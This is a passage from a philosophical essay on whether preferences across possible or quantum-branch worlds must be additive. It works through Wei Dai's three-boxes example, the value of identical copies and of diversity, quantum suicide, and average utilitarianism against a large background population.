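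Requiring one utility function for all worlds rules out the rescaled version and makes the weights unique. A sum can be written this way only if the agent also compares differences between histories in the same way in every world. Suppose that, in one world, getting a peach instead of a pear makes up for a larger loss elsewhere than getting an apple instead of an orange does. In any other world, the first exchange must then make up for at least as large a loss as the second. Wakker states this condition for an agent that is uncertain which of several states of nature is the true one, and proves that a continuous preference that meets it can be represented by a weighted sum with a common utility function. The utility function is also unique, apart from its zero and unit. This version needs only two worlds that matter, because the condition on differences already implies the cancellation that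 the Thomsen condition was needed to supply.

Even so, the uniqueness depends on using one utility function for both worlds. The rescaled agent makes the same choices as the original agent, so its choices also meet Wakker's condition. If we assume that an apple has the same value in both worlds, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but someone who thinks the agent cares more about fruit in one world can give different weights without contradicting any of its choices.

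This was part of what puzzled Dai, since people treat beliefs as more objective than values. His example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an idealized humanity would want. The AI would do this partly by correcting mistaken human beliefs, while treating human values with much more respect. If the same preferences fit many combinations of weights and utilities, someone has to decide which part the AI may correct.

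Dai tentatively explained how people divide preferences into beliefs and values by pointing to two practical benefits. An agent that keeps the two separate has to revise only its beliefs when it learns something. And if people start from the same beliefs and put their differences into their values, one person can tell another what they have concluded without passing on all the evidence. These are good reasons to want a conventional division, but they do not show that one division is correct.

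### Dai's three boxes

In the comments under the same post, Dai described a choice that expected utility seems to forbid and his own theory allows. You may take one of three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and contains an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss that has already happened. Dai added that the universe ends as soon as you have eaten the fruit, to rule out later consequences.

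We can treat heads and tails as two worlds. The transparent boxes then give (apple, apple) and (orange, orange). If the opaque box contains an apple on heads and an orange on tails, it gives (apple, orange), with a penny less in each world.

An agent with one common utility function never pays the penny, whatever the weights and utilities are. If the weights add up to 1, the opaque box is worth w1 × u(apple) + w2 × u(orange) before the cost is subtracted. This is a weighted average of the two utilities, so it cannot exceed the higher one. For example, if an apple is worth 10, an orange is worth 8 and the weights are equal, the average is 9, and the agent should take the apple for free. If the two fruits are equally good, all the boxes are equally good before the cost, and paying the penny makes the opaque box worse.

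Dai first claimed that no agent that maximizes expected utility could have a reason to choose the opaque box. He later noticed that separability alone does not imply this, because the agent's taste in fruit may differ between the worlds. Someone might feel that an apple suits a world where the coin landed heads and an orange suits one where it landed tails. Give the preferred fruit in each world a value of 1 and the other fruit a value of 0:

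| Multiverse state | Value in heads world | Value in tails world | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (apple, apple) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (orange, orange) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (apple, orange) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (orange, apple) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This agent will gladly pay a penny for the opaque box, and its preferences fit a sum. But it would refuse an opaque box with the fruits swapped, which gives it the worst result. As Dai concluded, preferences that fit a sum can't favor both kinds of opaque box over the transparent ones.

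So the test is whether the agent ranks (apple, orange) and (orange, apple) above both (apple, apple) and (orange, orange). Suppose that a sum f1 + f2 represented such an agent:

- (apple, orange) beats (apple, apple), so f1(apple) + f2(orange) > f1(apple) + f2(apple), and therefore f2(orange) > f2(apple).
- (orange, apple) beats (orange, orange), so f1(orange) + f2(apple) > f1(orange) + f2(orange), and therefore f2(apple) > f2(orange).

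These contradict each other, so no sum represents the agent's preferences. Charging a penny for the mixed results does not remove the contradiction, because it only makes them less attractive. The proof uses only the fact that equal terms cancel, so it does not require Debreu's theorem or its continuity assumptions. It also applies to an agent that wants the two worlds to match and so ranks both uniform results above both mixed ones.

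The vaccine case has the same structure once we add a fourth button, which gives vaccine B to the original and vaccine A to the copy. If the goal is for at least one person to receive a vaccine that works, this button is as good as button C, and both are better than giving everyone the same vaccine. With only the first three buttons, one could explain the choice of C by supposing that vaccine A is more valuable for the original and vaccine B for the copy, but the fourth button rules this out.

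### Variety within a world and across worlds

Several readers thought Dai had underestimated ordinary expected utility. One pointed out that an agent with an ordinary utility function can prefer a varied diet if the value it assigns to the next fruit depends on what it has eaten recently. Such an agent might choose a random supply of fruit over apples forever or oranges forever.

This is correct, but the variety it describes occurs within each world. An agent that eats an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday has a history that contains both, and we can assign that history as high a utility as we like. The agent in Dai's example eats one piece of fruit in each world, so neither history contains variety. If it pays for the opaque box because it wants both fruits to be eaten somewhere, neither history alone contains its reason.

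Another reader pointed out that a Nintendo is better than a PlayStation if you have a Nintendo game, and worse if you have a PlayStation game. Dai answered that the console and the game are in the same world, so independence allows them to be complements, like the pair of shoes. The case would be a counterexample only if the console were in one world and the game in another, and you still cared whether they matched.

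Randomness is also a poor way to get variety within a single world. One commenter observed that an agent that can remember or coordinate its choices does better to alternate between apples and oranges than to toss a coin each time, since the coin might give it apples all week. A coin is useful when the agent cannot remember its past choices, or when several agents have to spread out without communicating. Another commenter imagined that the agent chooses a box only once, and that this choice settles what it will eat for the rest of its life. The third box could then be the best, but only because it now offers a varied series of fruits, which neither of the other boxes contains, instead of a coin toss between what those two boxes give.

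Someone might also want the third box for reasons unrelated to fruit. One reader of the discussion admitted being fairly likely to pay the penny out of fondness for the number three. Others might enjoy a surprise. Dai said we could replace the boxes with three identical buttons, but a critic objected that the buttons would still be in different places. An ordinary utility function can represent all these tastes, because surprise and the position of a button are features of what happens within each world.

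One could try to make the preference for variety across worlds look ordinary in the same way, by describing the first world's outcome as "an apple here and an orange in the other world". The term for the first world would then depend on what happens in the second, so the formula would no longer assign value to each world separately.

### Whether such an agent has beliefs about which world is real

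Dai concluded that an agent that chooses the opaque box because it prefers mixed results cannot "be said to have a belief" about which of the two worlds is real. If an agent's preferences fit a weighted sum with a common utility function, we can interpret the weights as degrees of belief, as economists often do, but without such a sum there are no weights to interpret. Dai added that an updateless agent may still have beliefs about mathematical facts, such as what a given program will do if the agent returns a given output.

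Nesov thought it misleading to equate an agent's beliefs with its starting weights, because what it knows also includes what it has observed. An updateless agent can still respond to seeing heads, whether or not its preferences are additive, so it has something much like a belief about the coin, even if we can't put a number on how likely it considers each world. Dai agreed that we can divide an updateless agent's preferences into beliefs and values this way, but thought people usually draw the line closer to the one between probability and utility.

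Dai's conclusion also depends on how the weights enter the agent's preferences. An agent that just likes mixed results may have no weights. Another agent might want apples to receive as close to half of the total weight as possible. If its two worlds have weights 0.6 and 0.4, the uniform results are 0.5 away from that target and the mixed results are only 0.1 away. The agent therefore prefers both mixed results, and no sum of values across the worlds represents its preferences, even though they depend on the weights. If there were more worlds, we could estimate the weights from its choices by observing which sets of worlds it treats as closest to half. So an agent can have weights without having additive preferences, and whether those weights are beliefs or degrees of caring is as open as it was for an agent that adds.

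## Caring about diversity across branches

An agent that buys Dai's opaque box because it wants both fruits eaten somewhere prefers variety across worlds. This preference looks like a whim when it concerns apples and oranges, but many people similarly think that a second copy of a life adds less value than the first.

### How much a second copy adds

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living the same life N times is about N times as valuable as living it once, or only about as valuable. He imagines software that emulates a person, Alice, on sealed computers that nobody outside observes. The emulations affect no one else, so the only reason to run them is that a typical human life is good in itself. Every copy has the same simulated surroundings and uses the same stored string of random numbers, so the copies never diverge. Copying one emulation would probably cost less than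 scanning N different brains, so if identical lives are worth as much as different ones, we should choose a great many Alices over a smaller number of different people.

In Livermore (2024), *Valuing Diversity*, a society of biological humans can send out many colony ships carrying genetic copies of the same founders, or fewer ships with unique founders. The copied colonies will stay very similar, but they will contain more people and more total well-being. Livermore stipulates that the extra ships outweigh any added risk from sameness, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. Anyone who still thinks the varied colonies are better in some respect values diversity for its own sake. Livermore does, and he treats diversity of experience as one consideration alongside the amount of well-being and its distribution. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*,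 ask whether diversity of any kind is valuable for its own sake, since most earlier work concerned either species or social groups.

Wei Dai's version of the question, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, is a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose we all live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it run on separate servers. The organization that maintains them has almost run out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe, or it can place a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is 1 either way, so a utilitarian who counts every copy in full is indifferent. Dai preferred to keep one copy for certain and guessed that most people would agree.

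One reader attributed this to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so risk aversion about copies would also need an explanation, and the obvious one is that extra copies are worth less. Dai said he arrived at the case by asking whether utilitarians value individuals independently in the same sense that expected utility theory values possible worlds independently. He thought the case showed that they do not.

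### From copies to branches

Livermore compares whole worlds as alternative possibilities and does not discuss branches, but Dai does. If other branches contain copies of us, Dai's intuition seems to imply that we should not much mind dying here as long as some copies live on. He thought the intuition clearly does not extend fully to branches, but he had no theory of why. *MWI, copies and probability* (MWI is the many-worlds interpretation) quotes his later summary of the problem, which is that many people value extra copies of themselves in other branches, do not value extra copies merely elsewhere in space, and think they ought to value both kinds in the same way. They have to give up at least one of these views.

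Part of the explanation may be that branches rarely hold exact copies for long. Dai's simulations remain identical forever, whereas two successors of one experimenter see different results and then live different lives. Losing one of them means losing a life that nobody else lives in quite the same way. This would justify caring about other branches while still holding that exact copies add little value.

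*the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a LessWrong post, applies an extreme form of the view, which it calls Ignore-Copies, to branches. On this view, the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. Suppose a computer built from dominoes could be conscious. Cutting every domino in half would give us two systems carrying out the same computation, but it seems odd that the cut should create a second mind. *Ethics in Many Worlds* similarly compares branches that have not yet diverged to a stack of a dozen transparent sheets printed with the same picture. It is unclear whether the stack contains a dozen pictures or one.

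Ignore-Copies fits badly with some explanations of quantum probability. The physicist David Deutsch derived the Born rule from principles about rational choice, and the post applies the same steps to twelve ordinary computers that all have the same experience. The steps imply that rewarding eight of the computers is worth 2/3 of the reward and rewarding six is worth 1/2, so the shared mind should prefer rewarding eight. Someone who ignores copies must consider the two options equally good and therefore reject the steps, and it would be strange to then accept them for branches. An agent that only discounts copies can still prefer eight rewards to six, but it denies that the value rises in proportion to the number of computers rewarded.

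### A formula for diversity

We can write such a preference as

V = g(W1) + g(W2) + ... , with one term for each type of history.

Here W1 is the total weight of the branches that contain the first type, W2 is the total weight of those that contain the second, and so on. The function g is concave, so each further unit of weight adds less than the one before. If g were a straight line, V would be an ordinary weighted sum.

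*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* recounts an example from the philosopher Tim Maudlin that fits the formula. A student who wants to study both physics and history full-time lets a quantum coin decide, and so studies physics on one branch and history on the other. Suppose the two subjects are equally good and g is the square root.

| What the student studies | Value |
|---|---|
| Physics on both of two equal branches | √1 = 1 |
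| Physics on one branch, history on the other | √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 |
| Physics with weight 0.9, history with weight 0.1 | √0.9 + √0.1 ≈ 1.26 |

History on both branches is also worth 1, so the student ranks both mixed results above both uniform ones. No sum with one term per world can represent this pattern. The student will also pay to randomize by coin toss, accepting a fee of up to 29% if it lowers the value of every history by the same proportion.

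The student may even randomize between a better subject and a worse one. Suppose studying history is only half as good as studying physics, and we multiply each term by the value of its subject. Physics everywhere is still worth 1, but the best plan gives history a weight of 0.2, for a total of √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 1.12. Every branch would go at least as well if the student chose physics. Livermore accepts this kind of loss within one world, where his view can favor an outcome for its variety even though someone is worse off and nobody is better off. The square root rises so steeply near zero that the student should give history some weight as long as it is worth anything at all. A function that rises less steeply there would avoid this.

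*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* responds to Maudlin's example by arguing that neither successor gets what the student wanted, because each misses one of the subjects. That is right if the student wanted to experience both. The coin toss makes more sense for someone who wants both subjects to be studied, no matter which successor studies which.

The formula also treats people on different branches unequally. In the 90/10 case, the history branch has one ninth of the physics branch's weight but contributes one third as much value, so each unit of its weight counts three times as much. Livermore sees the same difficulty in a case where a doctor can save either a few members of a rare culture or the same number from a large, homogeneous one. He suggests that equal respect may outweigh diversity when existing people's lives are at stake, and that diversity might count for more in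 decisions about who comes into existence.

Suffering is another difficulty. If g applied to bad histories, the tenth copy of a miserable life would be less bad than the first, and we could improve matters by making everyone's misery alike. Livermore therefore applies the value of diversity only to good experiences and counts repeated suffering in full. Some philosophers have called a similar asymmetry ad hoc. He answers that well-being and suffering are very different, and that treating them symmetrically needs justification as much as treating them differently does.

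We also have to decide how the formula treats copies within a branch. Suppose a quantum measurement decides the bet in Dai's simulation case. Keeping one copy puts this type of life on branches with total weight 1, and the bet puts it on branches with total weight 0.01, so the formula gives keeping one copy a value of 1 and the bet a value of 0.1. But we could instead multiply the number of copies by the weight of their branches. Dai (2003), in *Re: Parallel Universes*, used a quantity like this when he wrote an altruist's utility as a function of the measure of people who receive a reward. One copy on all branches and 100 copies on branches of total weight 0.01 then both come to 1, so the two options tie for every g, linear or not. An agent that shares Dai's preference, and wants to keep it when the bet is a quantum one, therefore can't treat copies in space and copies on branches as interchangeable.

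### Which histories are of the same type

All of these numbers depend on how we sort histories into types, and two simple ways of doing it cause serious trouble.

Suppose first that only existence matters, so that each type counts once if it occurs on any branch. Ignore-Copies amounts to this view. A commenter on the post imagined filling a computer's memory with a few gigabytes of random bits from a quantum source and running the result as a program. Across the branches, the computer runs every program that fits on it. If some programs are conscious, then every experience that a program of this size can have already exists, and no choice can add or remove one. More generally, quantum mechanics gives almost every physically possible history some weight, however small, so all the agent's options tie. The poster doubted the argument at first but came to accept it, and now hopes that Ignore-Copies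 and the many-worlds interpretation are not both true.

*What if exact copies don't matter but future experiences still do?* counts each type of momentary experience once, but includes in its value the expected value of whatever follows it. The agent's choices still matter because, although it cannot change which moments exist, it can change how often a given moment leads to suffering. However, an expected value is a weighted sum, so the agent goes back to adding by weight within each type's future.

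The square root avoids the tie more directly. Raising the weight of a good history from 0.0001 to 0.25 raises its contribution from 0.01 to 0.5. But now suppose that no two branches are exactly alike, which is realistic, since they differ at least in the positions of some particles. Every branch is then its own type, and the formula becomes a sum with one term for each branch:

V = g(w1) + g(w2) + ...

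The sum distorts the weights, and it now rewards splitting rather than diversity. A student who chooses physics everywhere already has as many types as one who tosses the coin, and gains nothing by paying for the toss. But if a branch of weight 0.5 splits into two of weight 0.25, because a single atom decays in one and not in the other, its contribution rises from √0.5 ≈ 0.71 to 2 × √0.25 = 1, although nobody's life has changed noticeably. Some arguments for adding branches by weight assume that a rational agent is indifferent to such splits.

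*Ethics in Many Worlds* illustrates what happens to an agent that values splitting. In its toy model, every branch divides in two each day, and someone can book either a five-hour spa treatment today or a two-hour treatment in ten days, when there will be 1,024 branches. If each branch counts in full, the later treatment provides 2,048 hours of pleasure and is far better. If each branch counts by the square root of its weight, the later treatment is still better, but by less. Each branch has weight 1/1,024 and counts as 1/32, so the later treatment is worth 1,024 × 1/32 × 2 = 64, compared with 5 for today's. A philosopher of physics told the essayist that the conclusion probably depends on being able to count branches, and that it disappears if we use weights whose total stays constant.

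This is a serious problem for the distorted sum, because physics does not supply a definite number of branches. Branches are large-scale patterns in the quantum state, and their number depends on how finely we describe them. An agent that used the sum could change the value of its options just by choosing a finer description.

### Similarity in degrees

The natural repair, grouping histories into one type when they differ only trivially, faces the problem that similarity comes in degrees. We could arrange a long series of histories, each almost indistinguishable from its neighbours, with a physicist's life at one end and a historian's at the other. Wherever we draw the boundary between types, two nearly identical histories will fall on different sides of it, and the formula will treat them as if they were as different as the two ends.

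Livermore makes a related complaint that measures which count species treat two species of ant as just as diverse as one species of ant and one of primate. He prefers a measure introduced by the economist Martin Weitzman, which is based on the distances between members of a set. We start with any member, repeatedly add the remaining member closest to any already included, and sum those distances. An exact copy therefore adds nothing, and a near-copy adds very little. If the two ants are 1 unit apart and each is 10 units from the primate, the ants alone have a diversity of 1, one ant and the primate have 10, and all three together have 11.

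Applied to branches as it stands, this measure would bring back the tie, because it takes no account of weight. A history on a branch of weight 0.0001 adds as much as one on a branch of weight 0.5. We can include the weights by taking the average distance between two branches. For every pair of branches, multiply the two weights by the distance between the histories, and add up the results:

D = w1 × w1 × d(E1, E1) + w1 × w2 × d(E1, E2) + ...

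If a life in physics is 1 unit from a life in history, then D is 0 when both branches contain physics, 0.5 when two equally weighted branches contain different lives, and 0.18 when the weights are 90/10. Splitting a branch into two near-copies hardly changes D, since the distance between them is almost zero. An agent could value the ordinary weighted sum plus some multiple of D. If the multiple were large enough, the agent would still pay for the quantum coin, but it would not care about a stray atom. So the trouble with counting types does not show that preferring diversity across branches is incoherent.

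The distances are harder to justify. Some comparisons are easy. Livermore notes that two horses have more similar experiences than a horse and a cat, which in turn have more similar experiences than a horse and an octopus. Others depend on which unit we compare. In one of his examples, three people each have three experiences. In the first world, all of them have X, then Y, then Z. In the second, Abe has X, Y, Z, Betty has X, Y, Y, and Caleb has X, Z, Z. Each experience occurs three times in each world, so the worlds contain equally diverse experiences, but only the second contains different lives. Livermore thinks lives are the most natural unit. With branches, we could also compare whole histories, and two histories may differ in a single life while billions of other lives are the same in both. An agent that values diversity has to decide which of these differences it cares about, and it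 can't derive the answer from quantum mechanics.

### Caring only about the best branch

The extreme version of this attitude is to care only about how well things go on the best branch:

V = the largest of u(E1), u(E2), ...

This preference also violates separability. If the first branch has value 3, raising the second from 0 to 5 is an improvement, but if the first has value 10, the same change makes no difference. Taken literally, the preference is useless as a guide to action, because almost every possible history has some weight, so the best branch is much the same whatever the agent does. It becomes useful only if we restrict it, for instance to the results of a single measurement.

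Restricted in this way, it recommends quantum suicide. The physicist Euan Squires described a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement decides whether the player dies instantly. The player dies in one branch and survives in the other, so only the survivor experiences anything afterwards. Suppose the branches have equal weight, a survivor wins a prize, and the player's present life has a value of 10, life with the prize 11 and death 0. The weighted sum for playing is 5.5, so an agent that adds value across branches should refuse. An agent that cares only about the best branch should play, since 11 is more than 10.

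Max Tegmark is one of the Everettians who think that the player should expect to survive, and *MWI, copies and probability* reports that quite a few of its readers accepted quantum suicide. Someone who accepts it need not care only about the best branch, and may instead average over the branches where they survive. The two policies can lead to different choices if the gun sometimes misfires. Suppose the player dies on branches of weight 0.4, escapes unhurt with the prize on branches of weight 0.4, and survives with terrible injuries, at a value of 2, on branches of weight 0.2. The best branch still has value 11. The average over the surviving branches is (0.4 × 11 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.6 = 8, so someone who averages should now refuse.

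Many prominent Everettians reject both policies. Sean Carroll argues that the branch where the player dies is just as real, and just as much in the player's future, as the one where the player lives. Many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion bad in itself, apart from the grief it causes others, and someone's survival on another branch does not remove it. Carroll adds that the successors are different people after the split, so a gain for one does not compensate the other for a loss. This last point is also awkward for expected utility, which lets gains on one branch offset losses on another.

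David Papineau holds that a rational agent should consider all its future branches, including those where it dies. People care about things they will never experience, such as what becomes of their garden after they die, so being unable to experience death is no reason to leave those branches out. He also thinks it is a mistake to apply the survivor's certainty of being alive after the game to the time before it, when survival had only half the weight. David Wallace adds that if the impossibility of experiencing oblivion were a good reason not to expect death, it would also be a good reason in a world without branches.

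*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that Wallace's comparison overlooks the fact that only branching guarantees that someone with the player's memories goes on living. It restricts the preference to the value of the player's own experiences, which leaves room for concern about gardens and bereaved relatives. On this reading, the dispute is about values, and a proof that rational agents weight branches by the Born rule cannot settle it, because the proof already assumes which branches the agent cares about. Wallace does not claim to have a conclusive argument. But the restriction is a large concession, because anyone who values other people's lives, or their own life for more than how it feels, has a reason not to play.

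An agent can want something to survive on some branch without accepting gambles like this. Suppose a civilization faces a disaster and has two plans. As with the two vaccines, exactly one will work, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the civilization adopts the same plan on every branch, it has an even chance of surviving on all branches or on practically none. If it lets a quantum measurement choose the plan, it is certain to survive on branches with half the total weight. An agent that adds value across branches is again indifferent. An agent that values survival by the square root of its weight gives the single plan 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5 and the measurement √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so it prefers the measurement, and it can act on this preference without reducing anyone's chance of living.

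## Caring about averages, and choosing against a large background

Besides valuing diversity, an agent might look at all the branches together because it cares about averages. Expected utility already resembles an average, because the weights of the branches add up to 1. In a LessWrong post, *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, PhilGoetz argues from this resemblance. Under expected utility theory, it is equally good for one of your future selves to have utility 10 and another 0, or for both to have 5. The same is true of different people under average utilitarianism, which values a population by its average welfare. PhilGoetz concludes that we should either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as maximizing expected utility.

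Wei Dai replied in the comments that independence is much less obvious for groups of people. Someone who dislikes a wide gap between the best-off and the worst-off may prefer group A to group B but reverse that preference when the same people join both, because the newcomers may widen the gap more in A than in B. Ranking groups by average welfare can also violate independence when A and B contain different numbers of people. We therefore have to ask which people an agent averages over.

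### Averaging within branches and across them

An agent might average welfare within each branch, multiply by the branch's weight, and add:

V = w1 × (average welfare in E1) + w2 × (average welfare in E2) + ...

Each term depends on one branch only, so this preference is additive across branches, although it is not additive across the people inside a branch. Another agent might average over everyone in all the branches, counting each person in proportion to the weight of their branch. If T1 is the total welfare in the first branch and n1 the number of people there, and so on, this agent's value is

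V = (w1 × T1 + w2 × T2 + ...) / (w1 × n1 + w2 × n2 + ...)

Both views could be called average utilitarianism. They agree if every branch contains the same number of people whatever the agent does, but they can disagree when the agent's choice changes how many people exist.

Suppose there are two branches of equal weight. In the first, the agent chooses between X, which creates one person at welfare 10, and Y, which creates nine people at welfare 8. The second branch contains nine people whom the choice does not affect.

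| The nine people in the other branch | Within-branch view: X | Within-branch view: Y | Overall average: X | Overall average: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at welfare 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All at welfare 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

On the within-branch view, X is better in both cases. The overall average is higher under Y when the other branch is miserable and higher under X when it is happy, so ranking options by that average violates separability across worlds. The other branch contains nine tenths of all people under X but only half under Y. If those people are badly off, having more people on our branch raises the overall average by reducing their share of the population.

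In *The Multiverse and the Veil*, a talk on population ethics under uncertainty, the philosopher Teruji Thomas gives a reason to prefer the overall average. He starts from two principles about ordinary lotteries. The first is that we should treat two choices alike if everyone who might exist in one has the same prospects as everyone who might exist in the other. The second is that we should treat them alike if they differ only in which people occupy which positions in each state. Apart from some technicalities, these principles together let us turn any lottery into a case without uncertainty. For a coin toss, we imagine that heads and tails both happen, in separate branches with separate copies of the people, and judge the result as a single population. If heads is twice as likely as tails, we include two copies of everyone in the heads branch. An average utilitarian who does this should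 maximize expected total welfare divided by expected population, which is the overall average, rather than expected average welfare, which Thomas calls the "naive view". Thomas dislikes average utilitarianism in any form, and uses the multiverse only as a metaphor.

But the result is strange for a real lottery. Suppose heads and tails replace the two branches, and the nine people on tails have welfare 0. Thomas's formula recommends Y. Yet only one side will come up, and judged by average welfare, X is better on heads and no worse on tails. The argument from exclusive outcomes therefore rules out choosing Y, so an average utilitarian who accepts that argument has to give up one of Thomas's principles. If both branches exist, the argument no longer applies, and the overall average is easier to defend.

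The within-branch view has its own problem with nearly empty branches. Suppose one branch has weight 0.001 and contains a single person, and another has weight 0.999 and contains a billion. Raising the lone person's welfare by 1 adds 0.001 to the weighted sum. Raising one person's welfare by 1 in the crowded branch adds about 0.000000001, so the lone person counts about a million times as much, even though their branch has about a thousandth of the weight. *Concerns with difference-making risk aversion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry about uncertainty. If you give any credence to the idea that only you exist, that possibility can dominate your decisions under average utilitarianism. The overall average avoids the problem in the branch example, since each person in the crowded branch counts 999 times as much as the lone person.

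### Adding people to a large background

The overall average looks far from additive in the example, but there the choice affects a large part of the whole population. Suppose that the background contains N people with average welfare A, and that the agent adds n people with average welfare a. (With branches of different weights, we count people by weight, so 50 people on a branch of weight 0.1 count as 5.) The new average is

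(N × A + n × a) / (N + n) = A + n(a − A) / (N + n)

If N is much larger than n under every option, the denominator is nearly the same whatever the agent chooses. The choice then depends on n(a − A), which subtracts A from each added person's welfare and sums the results. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks populations by such a sum, with A as the critical level. It is additive across both people and branches.

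Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove this result and say how large the background must be. Write C(X) and C(Y) for the values of n(a − A) under the two options. If C(Y) is greater than C(X), then Y also gives the higher overall average whenever

N > (nY × C(X) − nX × C(Y)) / (C(Y) − C(X))

For the choice between one person at 10 and nine at 8, the background needed varies a great deal with A.

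| Average welfare in the background | C(X) | C(Y) | Background needed for the average to favor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 72 | At least 1 person |
| 7 | 3 | 9 | More than 3 people |
| 7.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | More than 45 people |
| 7.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | No background is large enough |

In the last row, the two options are equally good on the additive view. The theorem does not settle such ties, and here X gives a slightly higher overall average however large the background is. Above 7.75, X is better on both views.

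The theorem covers many other views. Under a "variable value" view, each extra life adds less as the population grows. With a large enough background, choices under this view again follow n(a − A), although Tarsney and Thomas can give no general figure for how large the background must be. If an agent subtracts a smooth measure of inequality from the total or the average, its choices approach those of an additive view that sums a different function of each person's welfare. The shape of that function depends on the whole distribution of welfare in the background. The theorem also covers the sizes of differences in value between options, not only how the options rank. So if the background is sure to be large enough, the original view and its additive counterpart will agree about which of two lotteries has the higher expected value.

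One of the views they examine does not approach a sum of this kind. It ranks people from worst-off to best-off and multiplies each person's welfare by a factor that shrinks geometrically, say 0.9 for the worst-off, 0.81 for the next, and so on. If the background contains at least 86 people, all at 100, then adding two people at 99 is better on this view than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes so late in the ranking that the extra 900 units hardly count. As the background grows, the better-off person's weight shrinks towards nothing compared with the worse-off person's, which no fixed set of weights can match.

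### How large the real background is

Tarsney and Thomas had in mind a background of past animals and distant civilizations, not quantum branches. Fewer than 10 billion humans are alive today, while a cautious estimate is that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. The background also includes more than the individuals whom a choice leaves unaffected. If one option creates Ann at welfare 6 and another creates Bob at welfare 6, the background includes one person at 6, because only the number of individuals at each welfare level matters. An Everettian can add the branches that separated from ours before the choice.

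Even so, a choice may affect more people than the background contains. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's cases, 10^10 people alive now can make sacrifices to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from existing. Average welfare is 1 for the present generation, 2 for the future people and 0 for the background. The catastrophe initially has a probability of one half. The table shows how much average welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

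| Size of the background | Sacrifice on the average view | Sacrifice on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.02 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A background population of 10^13 is a thousand times the size of the present generation, but the two views still differ by a factor of 5,000 because the future people greatly outnumber the background population.

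The theorem also assumes a finite population. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an infinite background should make the agreement exact, but they note that its average must first be defined. Thomas explains in his talk why this is hard. If infinitely many people are at welfare level 10 and infinitely many at −1, we can sort them into groups with a thousand of the first for each of the second, or the other way round, so the average could come out near 10 or near −1. Branch weights remove part of the difficulty because they add up to 1 however many branches there are, but they do not help if space is infinite within each branch.

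The theorem also doesn't show that value is fundamentally additive. It may make the average view less attractive, because the view takes on the faults of additive views that it was supposed to avoid. One is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some enormous population of barely worthwhile lives is better. If the background is vast and its average welfare is 0, the average view implies that adding 2,000 people at welfare 1 is better than adding ten at welfare 100, since 2,000 is more than 1,000. A second fault appears if the background average is 10. Adding one person in agony at −100 is then better than adding 1,000 people at 9, since the total shortfall from the average is 110 rather than 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas find such implications nearly as counterintuitive as those of additive views. They point out that a critical-level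 view faces only one of the two problems, depending on its critical level, whereas the average view faces each of them against some background.

### Rates of change as weights

The proof for views that subtract inequality uses a method that applies well beyond averages. Tarsney and Thomas hold the background distribution fixed, add a small quantity of people at one welfare level, and calculate how fast the value changes. They use that rate as the value of a person at that level. For the average, the rate is proportional to the person's welfare minus the background average, A.

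If the value function is smooth, the rates for different changes add up. Suppose the background contains 1,000 people at welfare 5. Adding ten people at 8 raises the average by 30/1,010 ≈ 0.0297, and adding ten at 6 raises it by 10/1,010 ≈ 0.0099. The two gains sum to 0.0396, only slightly more than the 40/1,020 ≈ 0.0392 gained by making both additions. With groups of 1,000 instead of ten, the separate gains of 1.5 and 0.5 sum to 2, but the joint gain is only 1.33.

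Now suppose that a policy adds n1 people with average welfare a1 on one branch, n2 people with average welfare a2 on another, and so on, and that these people are few compared with the background. An agent that cares about the overall average will rank such policies almost exactly by

w1 × n1(a1 − A) + w2 × n2(a2 − A) + ...

This has the form of an expected utility, with n(a − A) as the utility of what happens on each branch. Someone who saw only the agent's small choices would take it for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. They could discover the difference by offering it a choice that affects a large part of the population, or by watching what it does when it learns something new about the background. The new information would change A, so the agent would seem to change its utility function.

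The same holds for other smooth preferences over multiverse states. Under the diversity formula, for example, a little more weight on one type of history is worth the added weight times the slope of g at that type's existing total. So an agent's preferences can be non-additive even if this makes little difference to its everyday decisions.

The approximation fails where the value function has a kink, however small the effects are. Suppose an agent wants the overall average to be at least 5 but does not care how far it rises above that, and the background averages exactly 5. Adding someone at 8 is worth nothing, and adding someone at 2 is a loss. But adding both is no loss, because the average stays at 5. No pair of rates can reproduce this, because the person at 8 is valuable only in combination with the person at 2. If the background averaged 4 or 6, a small choice would not reach the kink,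 and the approximation would work again.

It also fails when an agent follows one policy on a large share of the branches. Suppose the background is 1,000 people at 7.7, and an agent on one branch must choose between creating one person at 10 (X) and nine at 8 (Y). Y is better, because the background is far above the 45 people needed. But if agents on 100 branches of equal weight face this choice and reason in the same way, they will all choose X or all choose Y. The overall average is then about 7.91 under X and 7.84 under Y, so X is better. X becomes better once the policy covers more than 22 branches. An updateless agent therefore cannot treat its copies' decisions as background. The effect depends on the share of people, by weight, that the policy affects, so even a policy followed on every branch may have a small effect if it affects only a few people on each.

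### Whether remote facts should matter

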